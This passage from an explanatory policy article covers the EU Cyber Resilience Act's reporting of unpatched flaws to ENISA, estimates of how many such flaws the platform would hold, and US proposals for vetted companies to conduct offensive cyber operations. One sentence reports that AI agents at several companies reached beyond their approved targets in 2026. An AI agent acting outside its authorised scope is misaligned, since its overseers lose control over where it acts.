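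In October 2023, more than 50 security experts objected to an earlier draft of the act in an open letter, warning that dozens of government agencies would have a live list of unpatched flaws, that intelligence services might use it, and that thieves would want it. Legislators responded by letting a national team delay passing on a report for security reasons, for example during a coordinated disclosure. In exceptional cases, a maker can ask that ENISA receive only general information at first. The final act does not appear to include the explicit ban on intelligence use that the experts wanted, and each country still decides what its intelligence services do with flaws they find themselves.

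The European store of unpatched flaws should at least be small. Recorded Future counted 104 zero-day exploits worldwide during part of 2025. If makers reported 150 a year and took 30 days to fix each one, the platform would hold about 12 unpatched flaws at a time, compared with 1,200 in the earlier example for Gold Eagle. AI may raise the number, but even ten times as many reports would leave only about 120 on the platform. Attackers already know about these flaws, so a thief would also learn less from each. The early warning doesn't need to include technical details.

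The act could still discourage companies from looking for attacks, because the deadline starts when they learn of one. A manufacturer that collects no crash reports may never learn of an attack it would have to report. Under the act, however, reporting does not in itself increase a company's liability, so its lawyers have one less reason to advise against it.

### Companies in offensive operations

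Some American officials want companies to report flaws and also to help find and use them against foreign targets. In May 2026, Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon cyber official, said that the line between government and industry operations "is going to blur", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Officials*.

The economic argument is that private companies own most of the networks and the best AI models, so a government would waste money building its own. CEPA, a Washington think tank, makes this case and adds that the state must keep authority and accountability. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) describes an Atlantic Council report that makes a competitive argument, suggesting that the United States needs to strengthen its supply of exploits to keep up in cyberspace.

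In *AI-Cyber Operations*, Theo Bearman (2026), a former British government official who now researches AI security, supports an American lead in such operations if the government and industry create appropriate safeguards. His article followed a presidential memorandum of August 2026, which ordered a programme for authorised companies to conduct surveillance and "cyber effects" operations (ones that disrupt or damage a target's systems). According to CEPA, the safeguards are that the government vets the companies, their targets are foreign criminal organisations, and officials must approve each operation in writing.

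Written approval works only if the company can keep its tools to the approved target, which several AI companies failed to do with their own agents in 2026. An approval would therefore need to include technical limits on which networks an agent can reach and require logs that the government can inspect.

Offensive work would also create a conflict of interest for an AI company that promises to report every flaw it finds to maintainers, because its own operations could need some of those flaws to stay unpatched. The government's review may not catch this, particularly if the company keeps the technical details to itself, as the FBI's supplier did in 2016. Approval could require the company to submit every unpublished flaw it uses to the review board. Without such a rule, a maintainer who gets a report from the company cannot know what the company left out.
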